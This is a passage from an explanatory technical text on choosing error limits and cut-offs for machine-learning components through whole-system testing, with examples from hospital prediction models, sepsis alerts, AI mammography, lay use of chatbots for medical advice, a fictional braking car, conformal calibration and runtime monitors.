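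But the simulated doctors test patients first, and under the tutorial's assumptions only about 4% of healthy patients get a result that leads directly to medication. With the same disease and model, this cuts the average loss from a false alarm to about 0.002 and the cut-off to about 4%, if the test itself adds no loss. A 4% cut-off means many more tests, so the clinic may run out of staff before it has tested everyone above the cut-off.

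APLUS expresses a model's value as a share of what it would achieve with no limits on staff or follow-up. Jung and colleagues used the same kind of measure for the planning conversations at Stanford. They simulated 5,000 days by drawing repeatedly from 178 real admissions. They varied only the workflow and kept the same model, which had an ROC-AUC of 0.86.

| Workflow | Share of best-case value |
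|---|---|
| Staff can hold one conversation a day | Just under 50% |
| Conversations take two days to complete on average | About 75% |
| Conversations take four days to complete on average | 62.5% |
| Three conversations a day, two days on average, 10% of patients unavailable | 65% |
| As above, and staff reach half of the missed patients after discharge | 76% |
| As above, but staff reach all of the missed patients after discharge | 90.5% |

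Delays matter because 57% of hospital stays last three days or less. Following up half of the missed patients after discharge helped more than adding capacity for one more conversation a day in the hospital, whatever the starting capacity.

The simulation probably understates the effect of limited staff. It limits the number of conversations with correctly flagged patients, but needless conversations don't count toward that limit. In a real hospital they would also take up staff time, and a lower cut-off would lead to more of them.

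In *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021) simulated a workflow in which a clinician visits the eight available surgical patients with the highest risk of an emergency readmission, with no fixed cut-off. The clinician's working schedule therefore determines how far down the risk ranking they get. The data covered 19,331 admissions at a Los Angeles hospital, 969 of which led to an emergency readmission.

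| Working days | Patients seen | Readmissions among them | Net savings if visits prevent 10% of these | Net savings if visits prevent 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 866 | 258 | $302,000 | $115,000 |
| Monday and Wednesday | 1,705 | 423 | $469,000 | $162,000 |
| Monday to Friday | 4,199 | 672 | $524,000 | $35,000 |

Mišić and colleagues assume that visits prevent 10% of readmissions, which makes the five-day schedule the best. The last column shows their costs recalculated with 5%, which makes the same schedule the worst. So the best use of the model depends on how well the visits work, which is assumed in the simulation and unrelated to the model's accuracy.

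The timing of a score can matter as much as its accuracy. Two of the models had almost the same ROC-AUC, 0.73 and 0.74. With visits only on Mondays, the first identified 155 of the patients who were later readmitted and the second only 91, because staff could calculate the second score only on the day of discharge, and most patients don't go home on a Monday.

### A sepsis alert in use

Epic, which makes hospital record software, sells a model that warns staff about sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's ROC-AUC was 0.63, far below the figure Epic had reported.

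At its alert cut-off, the Epic Sepsis Model raised frequent false alarms and also missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is roughly 1,800 of 2,700 cases. The model ranked patients so poorly that no cut-off would have kept both kinds of error low.

Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as a miss. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. A hospital therefore has to define the disease and its time of onset before it sets a limit on misses.

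Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It performed better than the first version at every site, with an ROC-AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. To compare the sites, they used the score at which the model caught 60% of septic patients as a benchmark. The hospitals' own alert cut-offs may have differed.

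| Health system | Score that catches 60% | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 21 |

A hospital can't copy another hospital's cut-off. If Michigan used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and Emory would get many more false alarms with Michigan's 14. The alert burden is also heavy everywhere. At Michigan, 34 of every 35 alerts were not followed by sepsis within 12 hours, so by that count the alerts are worthwhile only if the benefit of catching one case outweighs the harm of 34 false alarms.

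The 60% figure also leaves out some of the sickest patients. Without a blood count, the model isn't reliable in the first hour of a visit, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. At Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If we count them as misses, the model caught about 42% of cases there. Some of these patients may have been so obviously ill that staff didn't need an alert.

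A model can also look much better when researchers count patients instead of predictions. Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but the usual evaluation takes only each patient's highest score before sepsis begins. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version of the model both ways on 31,951 hospitalizations. When they counted patients, the ROC-AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. When they counted every prediction, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.62 and only 4% of flagged predictions were correct. The prediction-level results are closer to what a nurse experiences if every high score raises an alert.

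Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for a few hours. Wong and colleagues found that this would greatly reduce the number of alerts in the four health systems, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), a study of another model in intensive care, also found that silencing helped. That model's net benefit was modest in one hospital database and limited in another.

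These figures don't show whether the alerts saved lives, because the 2026 study of Epic's model did not measure their effect on deaths. The staff's response to the alerts could also have distorted the study's accuracy figures. The study counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which can make a false alarm appear correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals switched models.

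### One or two readers for each mammogram

A randomized trial can test the whole workflow by comparing patient outcomes with and without the model. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI model first scored each mammogram. Two radiologists then read the mammograms it rated as higher risk, and one radiologist read each of the rest. The model also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

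| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of all found then or before the next screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row was the trial's main measure, because a cancer that appears between screenings may be one that the radiologists missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference is not statistically significant. The trial aimed to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher, and it narrowly did so. That is a good result, given that using AI also reduced the radiologists' workload.

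The increase in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant, but it doesn't mean that far fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Based on the published rates and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, there were about 82 of these cancers with AI and 93 without. The difference in cancers found at screening was much larger, about 340 with AI and 260 without. Those extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%, and some may be slow-growing cancers that would not have caused symptoms before the next screening.

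The trial validates one setting of one workflow. A clinic could save more of its radiologists' time by raising the cut-off for a second reader, but the trial doesn't show how many more cancers the radiologists would miss, because it compared only one cut-off with a workflow without AI. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the routing, since the radiologists in the AI group also had help finding cancers.

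Tracing the curve with further trials would be impractical. If the true rates are 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The rates at neighboring cut-offs would probably differ by less, so comparing them would require even larger trials.

A cheaper option would be to run the AI on the control group's mammograms afterward. For any cut-off, researchers could then take the mammograms that only one radiologist would have read and count the cancers that only the second radiologist found. But this would be an open-loop test, because those radiologists worked without the AI's help and might read the images differently with it.

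### People using language models for medical advice

The Swedish trial changed what trained radiologists did in a fixed routine, but members of the public who ask a chatbot for medical advice have no such routine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search.

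When given the full scenario and tested on their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

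The transcripts show that much of the loss happened before the models gave their advice:

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants often left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the person added more later in only seven of those. The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

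Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the conditions participants chose were hardly more likely to be correct.

A limit on the model's error rate would not have prevented these failures. A model that misses the condition in 5% of cases could meet such a limit, but its users missed it in about two thirds. All three models date from 2024 and current ones are much more capable, but better medical knowledge could remove only the model's own 5% of misses. Newer models might help more by asking about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned and making the most important advice harder to overlook.

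Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Access to the model did not significantly improve their reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted the results. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well participants did when using them. The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients, much as engineers replace a detector with an error model. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, their results varied less, and they only weakly predicted which scenarios would go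 wrong.

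## Choosing a threshold from test results

Once engineers have counted system failures at several error rates, ordinary statistics can turn the counts into an acceptance threshold. The arithmetic is short. The harder decisions come earlier, such as what counts as a miss and which errors to inject, and they usually affect the threshold more than the choice of formula does. The procedure has five steps:

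1. Define the system failure and the highest tolerable probability of it.
2. Run the complete system many times at each of several component error rates.
3. For each error rate, calculate an upper confidence bound on the failure probability.
4. Going up from the lowest error rate, accept each one whose bound is within the tolerable probability, and stop at the first that fails. The last one accepted is the acceptance threshold.
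5. Measure the real component's misses and false alarms at several cut-offs, and keep the cut-offs at which both are within their limits.

### A braking car with made-up numbers

The numbers in this example are fictional. A car has to brake for pedestrians who step into the road, and its engineers will tolerate a collision in at most 1% of these encounters. This rate would be far too high on a real road, but it keeps the number of test runs small. The engineers count an encounter as a miss if the detector loses the pedestrian for a full second when the car needs to start braking. Counting whole encounters avoids the problem that misses in successive images tend to cluster.

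The team simulates 1,000 encounters at each of three miss rates. The miss rate is the share of runs in which the software hides the pedestrian for one second at the critical moment.

| Injected miss rate | Collisions in 1,000 runs | 95% upper bound | Within 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.63% | Yes |
| 2% | 3 | 0.77% | Yes |
| 5% | 9 | 1.57% | No |

The upper bound is the collision probability *p* at which 1,000 runs would produce *k* or fewer collisions only 5% of the time, where *k* is the number observed. It solves

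Σ C(1000, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over *i* = 0, 1, …, *k*

With no collisions, this gives the rule of three. Four collisions in 1,000 runs keep the bound below 1%, but five raise it to 1.05%. At a miss rate of 5%, the car collided in 0.9% of runs, which is below the 1% target, but its true collision rate could easily be above the target. The team therefore sets the acceptance threshold at a miss rate of 2%.

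Next, the team measures the real detector on 2,000 independent encounters with a pedestrian and 2,000 approaches along a clear road. Suppose separate tests of needless braking have already set the limit for false alarms at 2% of clear approaches. With 2,000 trials, a 2% limit allows at most 29 errors.

| Cut-off | Misses | Upper bound | False alarms | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17 | 1.27% | 44 | 2.82% |
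| 0.4 | 28 | 1.91% | 25 | 1.74% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 2.03% | 14 | 1.09% |

Only the cut-off of 0.4 keeps both rates within their limits. At 0.5, the detector misses just two more pedestrians and raises far fewer false alarms, so it may well be the better setting. But 2,000 encounters are too few to show that its miss rate is below 2%.

The team now relies on two statements about misses: that the car collides in at most 1% of encounters when the miss rate is 2%, and that the detector's miss rate is at most 2%. Each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. The limit on false alarms and the measured false-alarm rate add two more statements, which lowers the confidence in all four to 80%. To raise it back to 90%, the team needs 97.5% bounds. The bound for 28 misses is then 2.02%, which is above the 2% limit, so the cut-off of 0.4 fails too unless the team tests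 more encounters.

Small tests also tend to produce stricter thresholds than necessary. Suppose the car's true collision rate at some miss rate is 0.5%, half of what the team tolerates. That miss rate will still fail a test of 1,000 runs 56% of the time, but it will pass a test of 5,000 runs more than 99% of the time.

### What the example takes for granted

The detector's true miss rate could be anywhere up to 2%, but the team tested only 1% and 2%, so it has to assume that a lower miss rate doesn't lead to more collisions. This is usually plausible, although tests have occasionally found fewer crashes with injected errors. In this example, each run either contains a one-second gap or doesn't, so the response curve is a straight line. The assumption then holds unless losing sight of a pedestrian makes a collision less likely.

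The straight line also allows a more efficient test. At a miss rate of 2%, only about 20 of the 1,000 runs contain a gap, and the other 980 provide no information about what gaps do. The team could instead put a gap in every one of 1,000 runs and in none of another 1,000. Suppose the car collides in 170 runs with a gap and in none without. The upper bounds are about 19.1% and 0.3%, and the highest acceptable miss rate is

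(1% − 0.3%) / (19.1% − 0.3%) ≈ 3.7%

This threshold is nearly twice the original, and finding it took 2,000 runs instead of 3,000. The shortcut works only for errors that are either present or absent for a whole run. If several short gaps can add up to a collision, the curve bends, and the team has to test each rate separately.

The team also assumes that the detector's real misses are like the injected ones. To check this, the team can compare the lengths and circumstances of the 28 recorded misses with those of the injected gaps, and repeat the simulation if they differ.

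Finally, both sets of encounters have to represent the ones the car will meet in use, because a confidence bound doesn't account for unrepresentative data. If the team recorded all 2,000 encounters in summer, the bound of 1.91% applies only to summer encounters.

### Testing many error rates

Testing more error rates makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by luck. Suppose a team tests 20 rates that are all slightly too high, each with a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

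The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% equally among the tests. With 20 error rates, each may then wrongly pass only 0.25% of the time. In the braking example, this would lower the maximum number of collisions allowed in 1,000 runs from four to one. The correction is safe but stricter than necessary, because neighboring error rates tend to pass or fail together.

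Testing error rates in a fixed order avoids the penalty. Before seeing any results, the team decides to test 1%, then 2%, then 5%, and to stop at the first failure. The team can then accept an unsafe rate only if the first unsafe rate in the sequence passes its test. That rate has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of accepting any unsafe rate is also at most 5%, however long the sequence is.

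However, bad luck early in the sequence ends the test. If the runs at 1% had produced five collisions, the team would have had to stop without a threshold, even if the runs at 2% would have passed. The team could protect against this by starting at several points in the sequence and dividing the 5% among them, but it can't change the order after seeing the results.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, built a general method for setting cut-offs on such tests. The user chooses a tolerable risk α and a small probability δ, and the method looks for a setting λ̂ that satisfies

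P(*R*(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where *R* is the true risk, such as the probability of a collision. The outer probability refers to the luck of the calibration data, the examples used to choose the setting. For each candidate setting, the method starts from the assumption that the risk is above α and calculates a *p*-value, the probability of results at least this good if the risk were exactly α. In the braking example, the *p*-values are about 0.003, 0.010 and 0.46. The method then accepts settings using a Bonferroni correction, a fixed order or a more elaborate scheme.

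The guarantee holds for any model, even if the risk rises and falls as the setting changes. But the calibration examples must be independent and come from the same distribution as those in use. If no setting passes, the method returns none. If several pass, the user can choose among them with the same data without losing the guarantee, for instance by taking the one with the fewest false alarms.

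*Learn then Test* can also control several risks at once. A setting passes only if the largest of its *p*-values, one for each risk, is small enough. Angelopoulos and colleagues used this to tune three settings of an object detector, with separate limits on missed objects, badly drawn outlines and wrong labels. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) applies the fixed-order version to lists of recommendations, which grow until the next item could make the share of irrelevant items too high.

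These experiments control the model's errors on recorded data. A car company could apply the same method to the whole system by treating each closed-loop encounter as one calibration example and each collision as a loss. It would run the car with its real detector at each cut-off and count collisions and needless stops. The company would then not need to inject errors or assume that injected errors resemble real ones.

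Testing the whole system with the real detector is more expensive than injecting errors, because each cut-off needs its own closed-loop runs, with realistic sensor data or a physical car. The result also applies only to the detector tested, while an acceptance threshold from error injection can be reused for the next detector if it misses objects in the same way. A sensible compromise is to use injected errors to set a target for the people training the detector, and to test the finished system directly before release.

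### A guarantee that survives the robot's own movements

A guarantee based on a system's own recordings can also stop holding if the system starts to move differently. For example, engineers might record a robot driving around and use the recordings to correct its obstacle detector. With the corrected detector, the robot takes different routes and sees obstacles from new angles, so the recordings no longer represent the conditions it operates in.

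Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, avoid this problem by requiring the detector to be right from every position in a room, whatever route the robot takes. Their detector draws three-dimensional boxes around chairs. For each calibration room, they find the smallest margin they can add to all sides of the boxes so that the boxes completely cover every chair from every sampled position. A room with one very bad viewpoint therefore needs a large margin, even if the detector does well everywhere else.

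The team then uses conformal prediction to choose one margin for all rooms. This method ranks errors on known examples to bound the error on a new one. With 400 calibration rooms and a target of 85%, the basic version takes the 341st smallest margin. A new room then has at least an 85% chance of needing no more than that margin. This chance is an average over all the sets of 400 rooms the team might have drawn. To be 99% confident of reaching 85% with the set it drew, the team uses a slightly higher rank, which would be about the 357th.

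The resulting margin was 73 cm. The robot still has room to move because it treats space as blocked only if every view so far has marked it as occupied. The blocked area therefore shrinks quickly as the robot looks around. In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions, though it reached its goal slightly less often than with the uncorrected detector.

The team compared this 73 cm margin with one based on the average over positions, which was only 2 cm. In 30 arrangements of chairs in a real room, a four-legged robot using the 2 cm margin mistook part of a chair for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. With the 73 cm margin, 90% of the trials were safe. Averaging failed because a robot passes through many positions in each room, and one bad view can cause a collision.

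The guarantee is that at most 15% of new rooms will contain a sampled position from which the enlarged boxes fail to cover a chair. Any planner that reliably stays out of the boxes will avoid collisions in the other rooms. The guarantee holds only if the new rooms resemble the calibration rooms and nothing in them moves. Dixit and colleagues calibrated the detector in simulation, so the guarantee applies to real rooms only if the simulated ones are representative. The physical trials are consistent with the 85% target but too few to confirm it, since three failures in 30 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 24%.

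Stricter targets require more calibration rooms. Being 99% confident that at most 1% of new rooms will fail takes at least 459 calibration rooms. With exactly 459, the margin must be the largest that any of them required. The method also doesn't yet work for the braking car, because pedestrians move.

### When one limit is not enough

A single limit on the average failure rate can hide an unacceptable rate in some conditions. Suppose the braking car collides in 0.2% of daytime encounters and 4% of nighttime encounters, and a fifth of all encounters happen at night. The average is 0.96%, which meets the 1% target, but a nighttime encounter is 20 times as likely to end in a collision as a daytime one.

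The car's engineers could set separate limits for day and night, or for different distances, speeds or lengths of a miss. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which a detector's errors led to a violation of the safety requirement only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. Separate limits can therefore be stricter where errors are dangerous and looser elsewhere, which may make them easier to meet than one strict limit everywhere.

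*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) provides a worked set of limits for an experimental pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. They apply when the radar reports an object less than four seconds from a collision:

| What the limit covers | Range | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | 50 m | At most 7% |
| False alarms | 80 m | At most 0.1% per image |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss | 80 m | At most 1% |
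| Error in a pedestrian's position | 80 m | At most 50 cm |

The limit on sequences is much stricter than the 7% limit on single images. If misses were independent and happened in 7% of images, about 4% of five-image sequences would contain more than one, four times the 1% limit. To meet that limit, the miss rate would have to be below about 3.3%, or below 1% if misses came in long runs, so that a pedestrian was either detected in all five images or missed in all five. A team that checked only the 7% limit could therefore approve a detector that too often loses pedestrians for half a second at a time.

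SMIRK's developers also considered whether the driver can correct each kind of error. If the system misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but a driver has almost no chance to counteract a needless emergency stop. This helps explain why they limit false alarms so tightly, even though they rate a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard.

Each additional limit needs its own evidence. Four distance ranges and three kinds of weather make 12 combinations, and testing three error rates in each, with 1,000 runs per rate, would take 36,000 runs. To be 95% confident that all 12 limits are safe, the team also has to use a stricter bound for each. It makes sense to start with a few combinations that are likely to differ and split them further only when the results justify it. The National Academies report recommends beginning with a catalog of scenarios that together cover everything the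 system is meant to do, and checking the error rate in each.

### Cut-offs for monitors

Many systems have a runtime monitor, which checks the component during operation and rejects its output when something looks wrong. The monitor also has a cut-off, and a stricter cut-off catches more errors but rejects more correct output. A system that keeps rejecting its component's output may be of little use.

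*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines a measure for each side of this trade-off. Residual hazard is the danger that remains with the monitor in place, and availability cost is the useful operation lost to needless rejections. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues applied both measures to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested three monitors on 2,212 artificial images. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the intended range, the second compares each image's brightness, color and detail with those of the training images, and the third checks for unusual values inside the network.

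The last column below follows from their results. It gives the share of errors among the images that the monitors accepted.

| Monitors in use | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and angle | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image appearance | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
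| Position and network values | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the share of images that the system accepted but got wrong fell by about half, mostly because the monitors rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced the share to 12.0%. The system is wrong on accepted images almost as often as before. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors leave too little availability for a safety-critical system.

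The appearance monitor was meant for unusual images, so ordinary ones are a hard test for it. When the team added heavy blur or noise, the monitor rejected every image the network got wrong, but also nearly every image the network got right. In light fog, it rejected 37% of the images the network got wrong and 41% of those the network got right, so the error rate was slightly higher among the accepted images than among all the images.

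Engineers can control needless rejections much more reliably than missed dangers, because they have plenty of ordinary images to test on. Angelopoulos and colleagues set the cut-off of a monitor for unfamiliar images so that it would reject at most 5% of familiar ones. The monitor also caught more than 99% of images from a different dataset, but that result is weak evidence of how it would handle other kinds of unfamiliar images. According to the National Academies report, any such estimate assumes that the unfamiliar test examples represent those the system will meet later, which nobody can check before deployment.

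Kläs and colleagues therefore recommend using learned monitors of this kind but advise against including them in a failure budget. They include simpler checks whose effect can be measured. In their stop-sign example, cases in which the car has left Germany make up half of all use outside the intended area, and satellite positioning detects 99% of them. Including this check raises the miss rate allowed for the recognizer in tests from 0.0021 to 0.0025.

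None of these image counts measures a monitor's effect on accidents, which depends on what the system does after a rejection. An aircraft may be able to abandon a landing if it loses the runway for several seconds, but it can't do so on every approach. Ferreira and colleagues make a similar point about cars, where stopping for every object a laser detects would be too conservative. Engineers therefore need to choose the monitor's cut-off the same way as the detector's, using closed-loop runs at several settings and setting limits on both accidents and needless interruptions. The cost-ratio rule could help balance the two if the engineers can put a cost on each.

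### Changing the system, and testing again

If no cut-off passes, the engineers can retrain the detector or make the car more tolerant of errors. For example, slowing from 50 to 40 km/h near crossings shortens the braking distance from 12 m to less than 8 m, assuming a deceleration of 8 m/s². If the made-up car then had only two collisions in 1,000 runs at a miss rate of 5%, and the lower rates also passed, the acceptance threshold would rise from 2% to 5%. Driving more slowly may be easier than removing more than half of the detector's misses.

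Engineers can also program the car to slow down only when the detector's uncertainty is high. In an example from the National Academies report, a car can't identify an object 100 m ahead, so it slows and moves closer until the camera gets a better view. This turns some misses into short delays. The car's response then depends on how well the detector estimates its own uncertainty, so engineers have to test those estimates too.

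Any such change calls for a new response curve, because the old one describes a car that no longer exists. The National Academies report notes that small changes to training data, model settings or the operating environment can have very large effects on a system's behavior. Which tests the engineers have to repeat depends on the change:

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Planner, brakes or speed | Response curve for misses and for false alarms |
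| Detector | Miss and false-alarm rates at each cut-off, and the comparison of real with injected errors |
| Cut-off only | Miss and false-alarm rates at the new cut-off, if not already measured |
| Place, season or type of road | Check that both sets of encounters are still representative, and new tests if they aren't |

Some closed-loop runs of the finished system are also worthwhile after each of these changes, because the separate tests could miss an interaction between the detector and the planner.

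Repeated testing brings back the problem of lucky passes. If a team tests ten unacceptable detectors, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Using the same 2,000 encounters every time makes this worse, because the developers learn which ones the detector gets wrong and may improve it on those alone. They should keep a set of encounters for the final test only. If they expect to test ten versions, they can also limit each one's chance of passing wrongly to 0.5%, which keeps the chance of any wrong pass to about 5%.

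### What standards and regulators require

Safety standards have long set numerical targets for complete functions. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, limits the failure rate of functions that work continuously and the failure probability of functions that act only when needed. As Kläs and colleagues explain, these targets traditionally cover only random faults, so they are a starting point for setting a learned component's permitted error rate but do not determine it.

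In aviation, the tolerable failure rate depends on how severe the failure is. Minor failures, for example, are limited to one per 1,000 flight hours. EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, has published guidance on machine learning that covers the conditions in which a component is meant to work. Pai expects regulators to require a link between an aircraft's safety targets and its models' performance measures. But he finds that current guidance does not explain how to derive a model's requirements from a safety target or which measures and values are acceptable.

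ISO 21448 covers road vehicle hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as a camera system failing to recognize a pedestrian. It requires developers to define criteria for acceptable risk and show that the vehicle meets them. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, requires them to derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's. Under both documents, developers choose the numerical values and, for the most part, the method of deriving them.

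SMIRK's developers followed the process of ISO 21448 and a separate guide to safety arguments for machine learning, which calls for 34 documents and other items of evidence. They checked the four-second trigger against braking distances, but they adapted the limits on misses and false alarms from an earlier paper about a pedestrian detector for crossings, so that researchers could compare the two systems. Adapting those limits is reasonable for a research demonstrator, but it doesn't show that a 7% miss rate is safe for this particular car.

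The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles retesting for medical devices through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer can get certain future model updates authorized in advance if it describes the changes, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. The manufacturer proposes these pass marks and the FDA reviews them for each device, so there is no general formula here either.

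Meeting a numerical target may also not be enough. Kläs and colleagues add a requirement to reduce errors as far as is reasonably practicable. Under that rule, a team whose detector meets the 2% limit would still have to fix a known cause of misses if the fix took little money or effort.
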